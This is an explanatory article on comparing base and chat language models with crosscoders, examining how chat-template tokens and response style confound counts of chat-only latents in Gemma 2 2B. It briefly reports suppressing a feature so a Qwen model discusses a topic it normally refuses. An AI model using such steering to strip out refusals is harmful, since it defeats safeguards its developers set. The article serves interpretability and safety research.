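# Chat-template tokens and response style as confounds when comparing base and chat language models

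## Base models, chat models and how their activations are compared

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. A chat model is the same network after further training, called chat tuning, on following instructions and holding a conversation. Developers publish many models in both forms, so researchers can run the same text through both versions, record each one's activations (the numbers it computes internally), and look for what the tuning changed. This is called model diffing, after the "diff" programs that list the differing lines in two versions of a file.

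Such comparisons regularly find features that seem to exist only in the chat model. The chat model may have learned a skill that the base model lacked, or a value, such as an unwillingness to help build a bomb. It may also have just learned to handle the markers that framed every conversation in its training data, which the base model never had to do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found that 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on those markers.

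### The chat template

Language models process text as tokens, such as words, word fragments and punctuation marks. A base model takes plain text as input. A chat model's input must also show who is speaking, so developers place every message in a chat template, a fixed format of turn markers and role names. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on an open family of multilingual models, describes the template as a way to distinguish user messages from system prompts and assistant replies, and to separate turns.

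Google's technical report *Gemma* (2024) describes a formatter that adds this frame to every instruction-tuning example and to every prompt given to the finished model. Without the frame, a prompt is out of distribution for the chat model, meaning unlike its training examples. The replies may still be coherent, but according to the report they are likely to be worse.

Here is a very short Gemma exchange, token by token. The user writes "Hi" and the model answers "Hello".

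| Position | Token | Part of the template? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | beginning-of-text marker | no, it opens web pages too |
| 2 | start_of_turn | yes |
| 3 | user | yes |
| 4 | line break | yes |
| 5 | Hi | no |
| 6 | end_of_turn | yes |
| 7 | line break | yes |
| 8 | start_of_turn | yes |
| 9 | model | yes |
| 10 | line break | yes |
| 11 | Hello | no |
| 12 | end_of_turn | yes |
| 13 | line break | yes |

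Whether to count line breaks as template tokens is a judgement call. The examples in Minder and colleagues' glossary are start_of_turn, user, model and end_of_turn, but Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* includes the line break in both the separator between turns and the prefix that prompts a reply, so it belongs to the template. One could also argue for including the beginning-of-text marker, and such choices will somewhat change the count of template firings. A token's position matters too, since "model" in a question about toy trains is ordinary content.

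Ten of the thirteen tokens here are template tokens because the messages are so short. One question and one answer use ten template tokens regardless of message length, so with 500 tokens of conversation, the template makes up about 2% of the text. A feature with half its activations on template tokens is therefore concentrated on a very small part of what the model processes.

Five template tokens lie between the user's last word and the start of the answer. The model produces the first word of every answer from its internal state at the last of these tokens. In this example, it produces "Hello" from its state at position 10, the line break after "model".

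Other models use different chat templates. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that Llama 3 puts the role name between two header markers, and Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* shows that Gemma 4 replaces the turn markers of earlier Gemma models with new ones. Results about template tokens in Gemma 2 may therefore not apply to other models.

### From activations to latents

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, called the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, this vector has 2,304 entries. It can draw on all earlier tokens but not later ones, so the activation at position 10 above may carry information about the whole question. Minder and colleagues took their activations from layer 13 of 26 because they expected the richest representations to be in the middle of the network.

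Individual entries of an activation rarely correspond to anything a person could name. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than an activation has entries by spreading each concept across many entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network designed to separate these concepts. It holds a large dictionary of directions, called latents. Its encoder compares the activation with each latent and gives the latent a firing strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. The SAE is trained to keep this sum close to the original activation while keeping firing low. When this works, a few latents account for each activation, and a researcher can guess what a latent stands for by reading the passages on which it fires.

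A crosscoder extends this to two models. Both read the same text, which yields two activations at every token, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder takes in the pair and gives each latent $j$ a single firing strength $f_j$. The decoder keeps two directions per latent, one for each model, and rebuilds the activations separately:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{m} = \mathbf{b}^{m} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m} \qquad (m = \text{base or chat})$$

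Here $m$ stands for one of the two models, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{m}$ is that model's reconstructed activation at the current token, $\mathbf{d}_j^{m}$ is the direction that latent $j$ contributes to it, and $\mathbf{b}^{m}$ is a constant offset. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* (Kissane et al., 2024) describes the crosscoder more simply, as an SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end.

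The firing strength $f_j$ has no index $m$ because both models share it. A crosscoder therefore cannot represent a latent as active in one model and inactive in the other. Any difference between the models must appear in the latent's two directions, especially in their lengths. If only the chat model uses a concept, the base model's direction does not help reconstruct the base activation, so training can shrink that direction towards zero.

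The original design's training penalty also pushes small directions to zero. The penalty for a latent is its firing strength times the sum of the two lengths, $\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|$. An ordinary SAE on the double-length vector would instead use the length of the combined vector, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. With the combined length, shortening a small direction reduces the penalty less and less as the direction approaches zero, so there is little pressure to reach zero. With the sum, each unit of shortening reduces the penalty by the same amount all the way to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that using the sum is what produces model-exclusive features, and that the combined length produces none. The same pressure can also erase a base direction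 that was useful, and Minder and colleagues devised a test called Latent Scaling to detect such cases.

### Sorting the latents by length

The standard measure is the relative norm difference, where "norm" means length:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

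A crosscoder latent's relative decoder norm difference ranges from 0, when its chat decoder vector has zero norm, to 1, when its base decoder vector does. Minder and colleagues classify latents with values from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and 0.9 to 1 as chat-only.

Suppose a latent has a chat norm of 2.0 and a base norm of 0.1. The difference is 1.9, which is 0.95 of the larger norm, so the measure is ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975 and the latent is chat-only. If the base norm were 1.0 instead, the measure would be 0.75, which is outside all three classes. If both norms were 2.0, the measure would be 0.5 and the latent would be shared.

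The 0.9 cut-off allows a "chat-only" latent to have a base norm up to 20% of its chat norm. For a "shared" latent, the smaller of the two norms must be at least 80% of the larger.

These boundaries are conventions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set theirs at 0.05 and 0.95, while *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) finds them by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the observed values. The values also depend on the scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat model, which nudges the whole distribution towards the chat end, even for concepts that both models share.

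Comparing lengths also ignores direction. If a latent's vectors for the two models have equal length but point in different directions, the latent counts as shared, even though the models may use the concept differently.

### Where the method came from, and the hopes for it

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder. By 2018, according to the note, an interpretability team at OpenAI had formulated the problem of reviewing a model by its changes. The note deals largely with following one feature through the layers of a single model, but it also reports a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model, with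 between four and five thousand in each exclusive group.

Model diffing excited researchers because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so its changes ought to be fewer and easier to study than the whole network. Many worrying habits, such as flattering the user, also appear during fine-tuning. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) uses the popular image of chat tuning as a mask over the base model's raw abilities, and presents diffing as a way to study the mask by itself. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) adds that safety benchmarks cover only the risks their human writers have already thought of, whereas a list of differences between models might reveal one that nobody expected.

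Some later results support this hope. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the research behind Anthropic's post, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a feature exclusive to Qwen that controls its adherence to the Chinese Communist Party line. Suppressing the feature made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. This is clearly more than a formatting difference, but both models had been chat-tuned, so the comparison lacks the asymmetry between a base model and a chat model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested a variant of the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately trained to show a narrow behaviour, and it recovered a relevant latent in all ten. The best earlier crosscoder did so for six.

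Nobody has such an answer key for ordinary chat tuning, and the results have been harder to interpret from the start. Lindsey and colleagues said they had cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive features made no immediate sense. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fire about ten times as often as shared ones, many of them on seemingly unrelated text. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary, because a shared latent helps reconstruct two activations and an exclusive latent only one, so an exclusive latent must fire often to be worth including. Turn markers occur in every conversation, so they would suit such a latent well, though Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not make that connection. They warn that the features might reflect superficial differences in representation rather than real differences in how the models process information.

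Dumas and colleagues have since questioned whether the crosscoder should be the default tool. They lean towards an SAE that works directly on the difference between the two models' activations. This removes the shared dictionary, but both models must still be run on the same tokens.

### Measuring a difference in behaviour

Decoder norms describe how a model represents things, which need not affect what it writes. To test for an effect, researchers use patching: they replace one model's activation at chosen positions with another's, let the remaining layers run, and see how far the predicted next token moves. The yardstick is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. Suppose the untouched chat model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "The" 0.1, and after patching each gets 0.5. Then, with natural logarithms,

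$$\text{KL}(\text{patched}\,\|\,\text{chat}) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Swapping the two distributions changes the result. Minder and colleagues put the patched model's distribution first, as here.

### One text for two models

These comparisons assume that both models read the same text, which is awkward for base and chat models because only the chat model was trained on the chat template.

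The obvious approach is to give both models the official chat template, as Minder and colleagues did. The chat model was trained on this template, but the base model's training gave it little or no reason to use the template's special tokens. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produce gibberish.

Kissane and colleagues had the same problem with Gemma 2, where the official template "often breaks the base model". They instead labelled the speakers "User:" and "Assistant:" in plain text for both models. The base model can handle this format, but it omits the template specified for the chat model in Google's report. Kissane and colleagues were unsure whether their choice was principled, since some chat features might fire mostly on the omitted template tokens. Minder and colleagues later gave the missing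 template and a smaller dictionary as possible reasons why Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents than their own.

One could also give each model the format that suits it. But then the tokens would not match, and a crosscoder needs a matching pair of activations at every position. Kissane and colleagues rejected this option because the two models would have different tokens before the same message.

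So no format is neutral, and the choice can change the numbers even in studies that don't examine activations. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) scored Qwen2.5 models on how well their preferences between answers matched a reference ordering, using plain prompts so that base and chat versions would get the same input. In a repeat with the chat template, the chat version still agreed with the reference more than the base version did at every size, but the measured margin was much larger for two of the chat models. The choice of format therefore mattered little for ordering the models, which was the study's purpose, but it would affect an estimate of how much the tuning had changed them.

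### Two confounds

A confound is something that varies along with the cause under study and could produce the measured difference by itself. If only younger patients get a new drug, age is a confound, because their youth could explain why they do better. When researchers compare base and chat models, the cause of interest is usually a change in abilities or values, but the use of chat-template tokens and the style of the responses change too.

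Token position is one confound. A chat-only latent may exist because of where it fires. The chat model, unlike the base model, has been trained to respond to turn markers, so their activations would probably differ at these tokens even if both models gave the same answers to every question of fact or ethics. Averaging over a whole conversation mixes these tokens with ordinary words, so a large difference at a few markers can look like a general one. Token position does not explain every difference, however. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a different pair of models without any chat transcripts, the number of exclusive features fell by only about 20%.

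The other confound is response style. Chat models tend to write longer answers than base models do, in a steadier and more polite tone, and often with headings and lists. Although both models read the same text when their activations are compared, the style of that text affects the comparison. Minder and colleagues drew half of their crosscoder's training text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chat models, and their main patching test used answers written by the Gemma chat model itself. Such text is more typical of chat models than of the web pages on which base models mostly train. A latent that tracks the length or tone of an answer can then seem to represent something deeper, particularly if the passages that activate it also share a topic, such as medical advice.

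*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* includes a mixed comparison of the models' output. On prompts that invite introspection, the word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of answers from the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B and in fewer than 9% from the base version. The chat model received its prompts in the chat template and the base model received them as plain text, so training and format changed together. Training may well have changed what the model is inclined to talk about, but this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the format. The paper acknowledges this and proposes showing the base model a few worked examples in a matching format as a cleaner test. *As a Language Model* (2026) instead switches the template on and off to separate the effect of the trained weights from that of the format.

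A confound is a rival explanation, and it may be wrong in any given case. For example, one of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues examined fires almost entirely on template tokens, but it does so after the model has refused a request.

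## Which latents count as chat-only, and how many fire on template tokens

A chat-only label does not prove that the base model lacks the concept behind the latent. Dumas and colleagues recall that the first crosscoder trained for the Gemma 2 2B comparison, using the original method, produced thousands of chat-only latents, most of which looked like noise. Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the training penalty. Counting how many chat-only latents fire on template tokens makes sense only after removing those that falsely appear chat-only because of this penalty.

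### How the penalty creates false latents

Training minimises the sum of two terms. One is the penalty on firing strength times summed lengths, known as an L1 penalty. The other is the reconstruction error, usually the squared distance between each model's activation and its reconstruction. Training therefore leaves some error in place if removing it would increase the penalty by a larger amount.

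Suppose the chat model represents a concept with strength 2, the base model represents it with strength 0.5, and a latent fires with strength 1 whenever the concept appears. Let the penalty have a weight of 1. A base direction of length 0.5 reconstructs the concept perfectly in the base model but adds a penalty of 0.5. A base direction of length zero adds no penalty and leaves a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25, so its total loss is lower than at length 0.5 or any length in between. In the chat model, the same penalty only shortens the direction from 2 to 1.5. The latent therefore has a relative norm difference of 1, whereas the original strengths would have given 0.875, below the chat-only cut-off.

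Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. The base activation still contains the concept, but the crosscoder fails to reconstruct it, so it remains in the reconstruction error.

Their other problem, Latent Decoupling, can occur even when both models represent a concept equally strongly. Suppose a concept appears with strength 3 in both models and each direction has length 1. A single shared latent adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the L1 penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together also add 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6, and they reconstruct the activations just as well, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent.

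Real models probably use a concept in overlapping but different places, which makes a crosscoder more likely to learn a pair of latents, one chat-only and one base-only. If both models use the concept in some passages, only the chat model in others, and only the base model in the rest, the clearest description has three latents, one for each case. But the pair can cover all three cases with the same training loss and fewer latents. The base model then also uses the concept on some of the text where the chat-only latent fires. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in synthetic data. When two models had the same features but rarely used them at the same time, the crosscoder represented the features as exclusive, with similar numbers for each model.

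As a remedy, Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of *n* tokens, the crosscoder keeps the *n* × *k* firings that are largest when scaled by the summed lengths of the latent's directions, and sets the rest to zero. They set *k* to 100, so about 100 latents fire on an average token. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so a short but useful base direction can remain. It also discourages duplicates, because a chat-only and base-only pair uses two of the permitted firings where a shared latent uses one.

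### Latent Scaling

To find out how many latents were false, Minder and colleagues needed a measure that does not depend on the base direction. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the latent's chat direction and checks how much of it is present in each model. For latent $j$ and model $m$, it finds the multiplier $\beta$ that gives the best fit, and then divides the base multiplier by the chat multiplier:

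$$\beta_j^{m} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_i \left\| \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_i^{m} \right\|^2 \qquad\qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the text up to token $i$, $f_j(x_i)$ is the latent's firing strength there, and $\mathbf{y}_i^{m}$ is the vector being fitted in model $m$. If the chat direction has length 1, the solution is simple:

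$$\beta_j^{m} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, p_i^{m}}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

where $p_i^{m}$ is the component of $\mathbf{y}_i^{m}$ along the chat direction.

Say a latent fires on two tokens, with strengths 3 and 1. The denominator is 9 + 1 = 10. If the chat model's components are also 3 and 1, the numerator is 10 and the chat multiplier is 1. If the base model's components are 0.3 and 0.1, the base numerator is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and the base multiplier is 0.1. The ratio ν is then 0.1, so the base model has very little of this direction. If the base model's components were 2 and 1 instead, the numerator would be 6 + 1 = 7 and the ratio would be 0.7. It would then be wrong to call the latent exclusive to the chat model, whatever the length of its base direction.

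The method uses two sets of target vectors because the concept ends up in different places under the two problems. Complete Shrinkage leaves it in the base model's error, so the error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, comes from fitting the errors. For this fit, the method first leaves the latent's own contribution out of both reconstructions, so that the latent has something to explain on the chat side. Latent Decoupling moves the concept into other latents, so the reconstruction ratio, $\nu^{r}$, comes from fitting the reconstructed activations. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They expected even genuine latents to have reconstruction ratios above zero, since latents interact.

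A simplified case in their appendix shows what the multiplier β measures. If a latent either fires or does not, and the concept is either present with a fixed magnitude or absent, then β is that magnitude times the proportion of the latent's firings at which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.1 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at a tenth of the strength on every token where the latent fires, or at full strength on a tenth of those tokens and not at all on the rest. This ambiguity is very important for latents that fire on template tokens.

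### The counts for Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat models and computed the ratios on 50 million tokens of the training text. For calibration, they included a sample of shared latents, which should have high ratios. In the L1 crosscoder, many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared ones, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of the chat-only and shared latents did not overlap, and the chat-only latents' error ratios were close to zero.

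| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents that are false | 67.1% | 0.7% |

The percentages correspond to about 2,130 false latents in the L1 crosscoder and one in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and for medical knowledge.

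The L1 crosscoder still has about 1,045 chat-only latents that pass both tests, against 133 for BatchTopK, but BatchTopK has many more chat-specific latents below the 0.9 cut-off. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference, to match the number in the L1 set. More of them passed than in the L1 set at every common limit they applied to the two ratios. BatchTopK's 134 chat-only latents are therefore a clean sample, but a poor estimate of how many concepts chat tuning added.

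A stricter cut-off would not make the relative norm difference reliable for the L1 crosscoder. Of the five L1 latents that Minder and colleagues describe in detail, four pass both tests comfortably, yet their relative norm differences are only 0.903, 0.940, 0.945 and 0.947. The fifth, latent 51408, has a relative norm difference of 0.964 but fails with a reconstruction ratio of 0.59. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 would therefore exclude the four latents that pass and keep only the one that fails. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norm measure agrees well with the Latent Scaling ratios and takes less compute, so it is a reasonable substitute there.

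Other evidence suggests that the L1 crosscoder's false latents are artefacts. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's chat direction nearly matched a base-only latent's base direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), as Latent Decoupling would produce. They also had Llama 3.3 70B explain each latent, and scored how well the explanation distinguished passages that activate the latent from similar passages that don't. The chat-only latents with the worst Latent Scaling ratios got much lower scores. Latents with high error ratios also tended to fire more often, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This may partly explain the frequent, hard-to-interpret exclusive features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed to competition for dictionary space, although they studied different models.

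The 109 pairs also show why a "chat-specific" latent may not represent a new concept. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fire mostly in different contexts, and in a few they almost never fire strongly together. In those cases the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different places. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that the chat model learned during tuning from an old concept that now appears in new places. For example, if chat tuning taught the model to use an existing concept at the end of each user message, the result could look just like a new concept on template tokens.

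The count also depends on the tool. A crosscoder still favours shared latents under BatchTopK. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the combined error by 1.2, so it is favoured over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. They tried giving each model its own limit on firings, which removed the bias and produced more chat-only latents, but Latent Decoupling got worse and chat-specific latents did not increase. Dumas and colleagues got many more chat-specific latents from an SAE trained on the chat model alone, and from one trained on the difference between the two models' activations. When they applied Latent Scaling to an SAE trained on the base model, they could not make sense of the supposedly chat-specific latents. They list interference from template tokens as one possible reason.

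### Forty percent

The BatchTopK crosscoder has almost no false latents, so it shows much more clearly where the chat-only latents fire. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of these latents, or about 54 of the 134, fire mainly on template tokens, meaning that more than half of each latent's firings fall on such tokens. They took this as a sign that template tokens play a crucial role in shaping the chat model's behaviour, then tested this by patching at those positions.

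The 40% figure depends on counting firings regardless of strength and on setting the cutoff at half of a latent's firings. Latent 62019, which fires when the user states something false, shows the effect of both choices. Minder and colleagues describe it as more active on template tokens than a similar latent, and in one caption they describe its activity as mostly on those tokens. But only 47.5% of its firings are on template tokens, so it is not included in the 40%.

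Here are the fifteen BatchTopK latents they chose to describe, ordered by template share. The last column gives the reconstruction ratio from Latent Scaling, and a lower ratio means the latent is more chat-specific.

| Latent | Fires when | Template share | $\nu^{r}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38009 | the model has refused | 96.6% | 0.06 |
| 4622 | the user asks for detail | 93.3% | 0.08 |
| 50586 | someone has told a joke | 68.3% | 0.28 |
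| 54087 | the user wants a text rewritten | 58.7% | 0.14 |
| 24613 | the user's message is harmful | 54.3% | 0.18 |
| 10925 | the user wants a summary | 49.7% | 0.20 |
| 7736 | the topic is sensitive | 48.0% | 0.15 |
| 62019 | the user states something false | 47.5% | 0.22 |
| 69447 | the user specifies a length | 39.8% | 0.26 |
| 6583 | the model lacks access to the information | 38.7% | 0.25 |
| 20384 | the message contains stereotypes | 32.3% | 0.25 |
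| 2138 | the user asks about feelings or experiences | 27.5% | 0.43 |
| 70149 | the user wants harmful instructions | 27.0% | 0.22 |
| 58070 | the request leaves out needed information | 24.8% | 0.38 |
| 14350 | the user states something false | 16.0% | 0.33 |

Five of the fifteen latents are above the threshold, and three more are within three percentage points of it. Lowering the threshold to 45% would raise the count from five to eight. The fifteen were hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how far the overall 40% would move, but the template shares in the table are spread out and do not form two separate groups.

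The labels above for latents 24613 and 20384 differ from those in the corresponding table by Minder and colleagues, which assigns stereotypes to 24613 and harmful instructions to 20384. Their figures swap the two labels, and the example prompts support the figures. Latent 24613 fires at 77.2 on a question about building a bomb and at 14.5 on a question about why men are so evil. Latent 20384 fires at 0 on the bomb question and at 53.5 on the one about men.

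Minder and colleagues report that, among the chat-only latents as a whole, those with the lowest Latent Scaling ratios fire mainly on template tokens. The fifteen latents in the table also follow this pattern, with a rank correlation of about −0.74 between template share and reconstruction ratio. The two latents with the highest template shares have the two lowest reconstruction ratios. The three with the highest reconstruction ratios, 2138, 58070 and 14350, all have template shares below 28%.

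Chat tuning may have put its newest concepts at the template tokens, but Latent Scaling is also easier to pass there. It sums only over tokens where the latent fires, so if nearly all of these are template tokens, the result depends almost entirely on what the base model does there. Little in the base model's training would have led it to do anything useful with those tokens.

Suppose a latent fires 100 times with equal strength, 90 times on template tokens and 10 times on ordinary words, and the base model represents the concept at full strength on those ten words but not on the template tokens. The base multiplier is then a tenth of the chat multiplier, so ν is 0.1. The latent passes both tests, even though the base model represents the concept on every ordinary word where the latent fires. Latent 4622, with 93.3% of its firings on template tokens, would get about 0.07 under this pattern,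 and its actual reconstruction ratio is 0.08. Many other patterns would give the same number, so the low ratio is not evidence either way about whether the base model has the concept on ordinary words. Computing the ratio separately for template tokens and for all other tokens would be much more informative.

### A share needs a base rate

It is hard to say whether a template share is high without knowing how common template tokens are in the text. The usual correction is an enrichment ratio, which divides the share of a latent's firings that fall on template tokens by the share of all tokens that are template tokens:

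$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{template share of the latent's firings}}{\text{template share of the text}}$$

In a hypothetical 200-token chat with one question and one answer, suppose 10 tokens belong to the template, so the base rate is 5%. A latent that fired at random would have a template share of about 5% and an enrichment ratio of about 1. If the latents in the table had the same template shares in this chat, the ratio for latent 38009 would be 96.6/5 ≈ 19.3, close to the maximum of 20. Latent 14350 has the lowest template share in the table, with 84% of its firings on other tokens, but its ratio would be 16/5 = 3.2, so it would still fire on template tokens more often than chance.

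Firing rates show a similar pattern. If a chat has 10 template tokens and 190 other tokens, and a latent fires on 4 of the template tokens and 21 of the others, its template share is 16% (4 of 25 firings). But it fires on 40% of the template tokens and 11% of the others, so it is more than three times as likely to fire on a template token as on another token.

The base rate changes a lot with the text. In a very short exchange, where 10 of 13 tokens belong to the template, a latent that fired at random would have a template share of 77% and would count as firing "mainly" on template tokens. Adding 200 tokens of web text to the 200-token chat lowers the base rate to 2.5%, which gives a 16% share an enrichment ratio of 6.4. Half of the crosscoder's training text came from the web, so the choice of evaluation text matters. The table by Minder and colleagues lists template shares without base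 rates, so readers can rank the latents but cannot calculate their enrichment ratios.

The 40% figure for chat-only latents should also be compared with the percentage of shared latents that fire mainly on template tokens. It would be a striking concentration if that percentage were 5%, but would hardly stand out if it were 35%. Since chat-only latents tend to fire more often than shared ones, the comparison should ideally use latents that fire about equally often.

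### Where a latent fires and what it responds to

Even a very high enrichment ratio only describes where a latent fires. A latent that fires on the line break after "model" may still be responding to the user's question. One can test this with a minimal pair, two prompts that differ as little as possible, by keeping the template fixed and changing only the message.

Minder and colleagues read passages on which a latent fired at various strengths, guessed what it stood for, and then wrote prompts to test the guess. Latent 2138 reached a maximum firing strength of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" The template was identical, so the difference of 41.4 must come from the words. Both prompts also contain a question mark and the word "scared", so we can't tell from this pair whether the template, one of these, or something else produced the remaining 15.7. The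 template alone can account for at most 15.7 of the 57.1, unless it suppresses the latent in one prompt but not the other.

Latent 4622 is a more interesting case because 93.3% of its firings are on template tokens. From its template share alone, one might take it for a detector of turn markers. Minder and colleagues gave it four requests for an apple cake recipe, all in the same template:

| Recipe requested | Maximum firing strength |
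|---|---|
| detailed | 82.2 |
| lengthy | 80.6 |
| super short | 19.9 |
| one sentence | 0.0 |

The last request has all the usual template tokens, but the latent does not fire. So the template is not enough to activate it, and its activation depends on the kind of answer the user wants. "Detailed" and "lengthy" have almost the same effect, which suggests the label "request for detail" may be too narrow.

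Latent 6583 passes a harder test, in which two prompts have similar wording but only one needs current information. It fires at 52.4 when the user asks for the current gold price and at 0 when the user asks what determines it. Latent 10925 fires at 100.6 on a request to summarise a paragraph and at 16.7 on a request to critique the same paragraph.

The four latents related to refusal are easiest to understand side by side. Minder and colleagues gave each of them the same four messages:

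| Message | 70149 | 24613 | 20384 | 7736 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a bomb | 75.8 | 77.2 | 0.0 | 64.9 |
| Why men are so evil | 0.0 | 14.5 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| Dislike of French people | 0.0 | 20.1 | 47.9 | 43.6 |
| Whether sex should hurt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.2 |

Each latent responds to a different set of messages, whereas every column would be constant if the latents responded only to turn markers. Latent 70149 responds only to the request for dangerous instructions, 20384 only to the two messages about groups of people, and 7736 to all four. Their template shares range from 27% to 54%, and the share doesn't indicate which topics a latent covers. The messages differ in length and phrasing as well as topic, so they are not strict minimal pairs. Further evidence about the content of two of the latents comes from steering experiments, in which researchers add a latent's direction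 to the model's activations and read the result.

The evidence for latent 38009 is weaker. It fires at 44.8 after the model refuses to say something offensive about Swiss people, and at 29.1 after it refuses to say where Paris is. The question about Paris is harmless, so the latent seems to track refusal rather than harm. But both examples contain a refusal. The same question about Paris with a normal answer would show whether the latent stays inactive at the same markers without a refusal.

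At least some of the 40% of latents that fire mainly on template tokens carry specific information about the conversation, so they aren't all just formatting. The minimal pairs show that the chat model distinguishes a request for a long recipe from a request for a short one, but not whether this information is new. The base model may also make the distinction, at the word "lengthy" or elsewhere in the text. The pairs are also few, and they were written to illustrate existing guesses.

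### A crosscoder trained without the official template

If template tokens produce many of the chat-only latents, a crosscoder that never sees those tokens should have fewer. The nearest thing to such a test is the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on the same two Gemma models with plain-text speaker labels. They counted about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. (They call these latents "chat model specific", but they sorted them by length alone, so "chat-only" is the matching term here.)

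Minder and colleagues later analysed the same crosscoder and reported 265 chat-only and 98 base-only latents. The difference probably comes from the measure. The published code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, divides the chat length by the sum of the two lengths:

$$r_j = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|}$$

Like the relative norm difference, this measure runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for equal lengths, but the two differ between those points. A latent whose base direction is a fifth as long as its chat direction scores 0.9 on the relative norm difference and 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 on the measure in the code. A latent scores at least 0.9 in the code only if its base direction is at most a ninth as long as its chat direction. A cut-off of 0.9 therefore gives fewer chat-only latents with the code's measure than with the relative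 norm difference, and a cut-off of 0.1 gives fewer base-only latents. This could explain why both of the original counts are lower than the later ones, but it is a guess, because the original post gives rounded counts and no cut-off.

Scaling is another possible cause, since the code rescales each model's activations to the same average length before training. The chat model's activations are larger, so undoing the rescaling would lengthen the chat directions relative to the base ones, adding chat-only latents and removing base-only ones. The later analysis found more of both, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

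Both counts are far below the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. That is the fair comparison because Kissane and colleagues also used an L1 penalty. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 134 chat-only latents, fewer than either count. The two L1 crosscoders also read the activations at the same point in the network, which one source calls the output of layer 13 and the other calls the input to layer 14.

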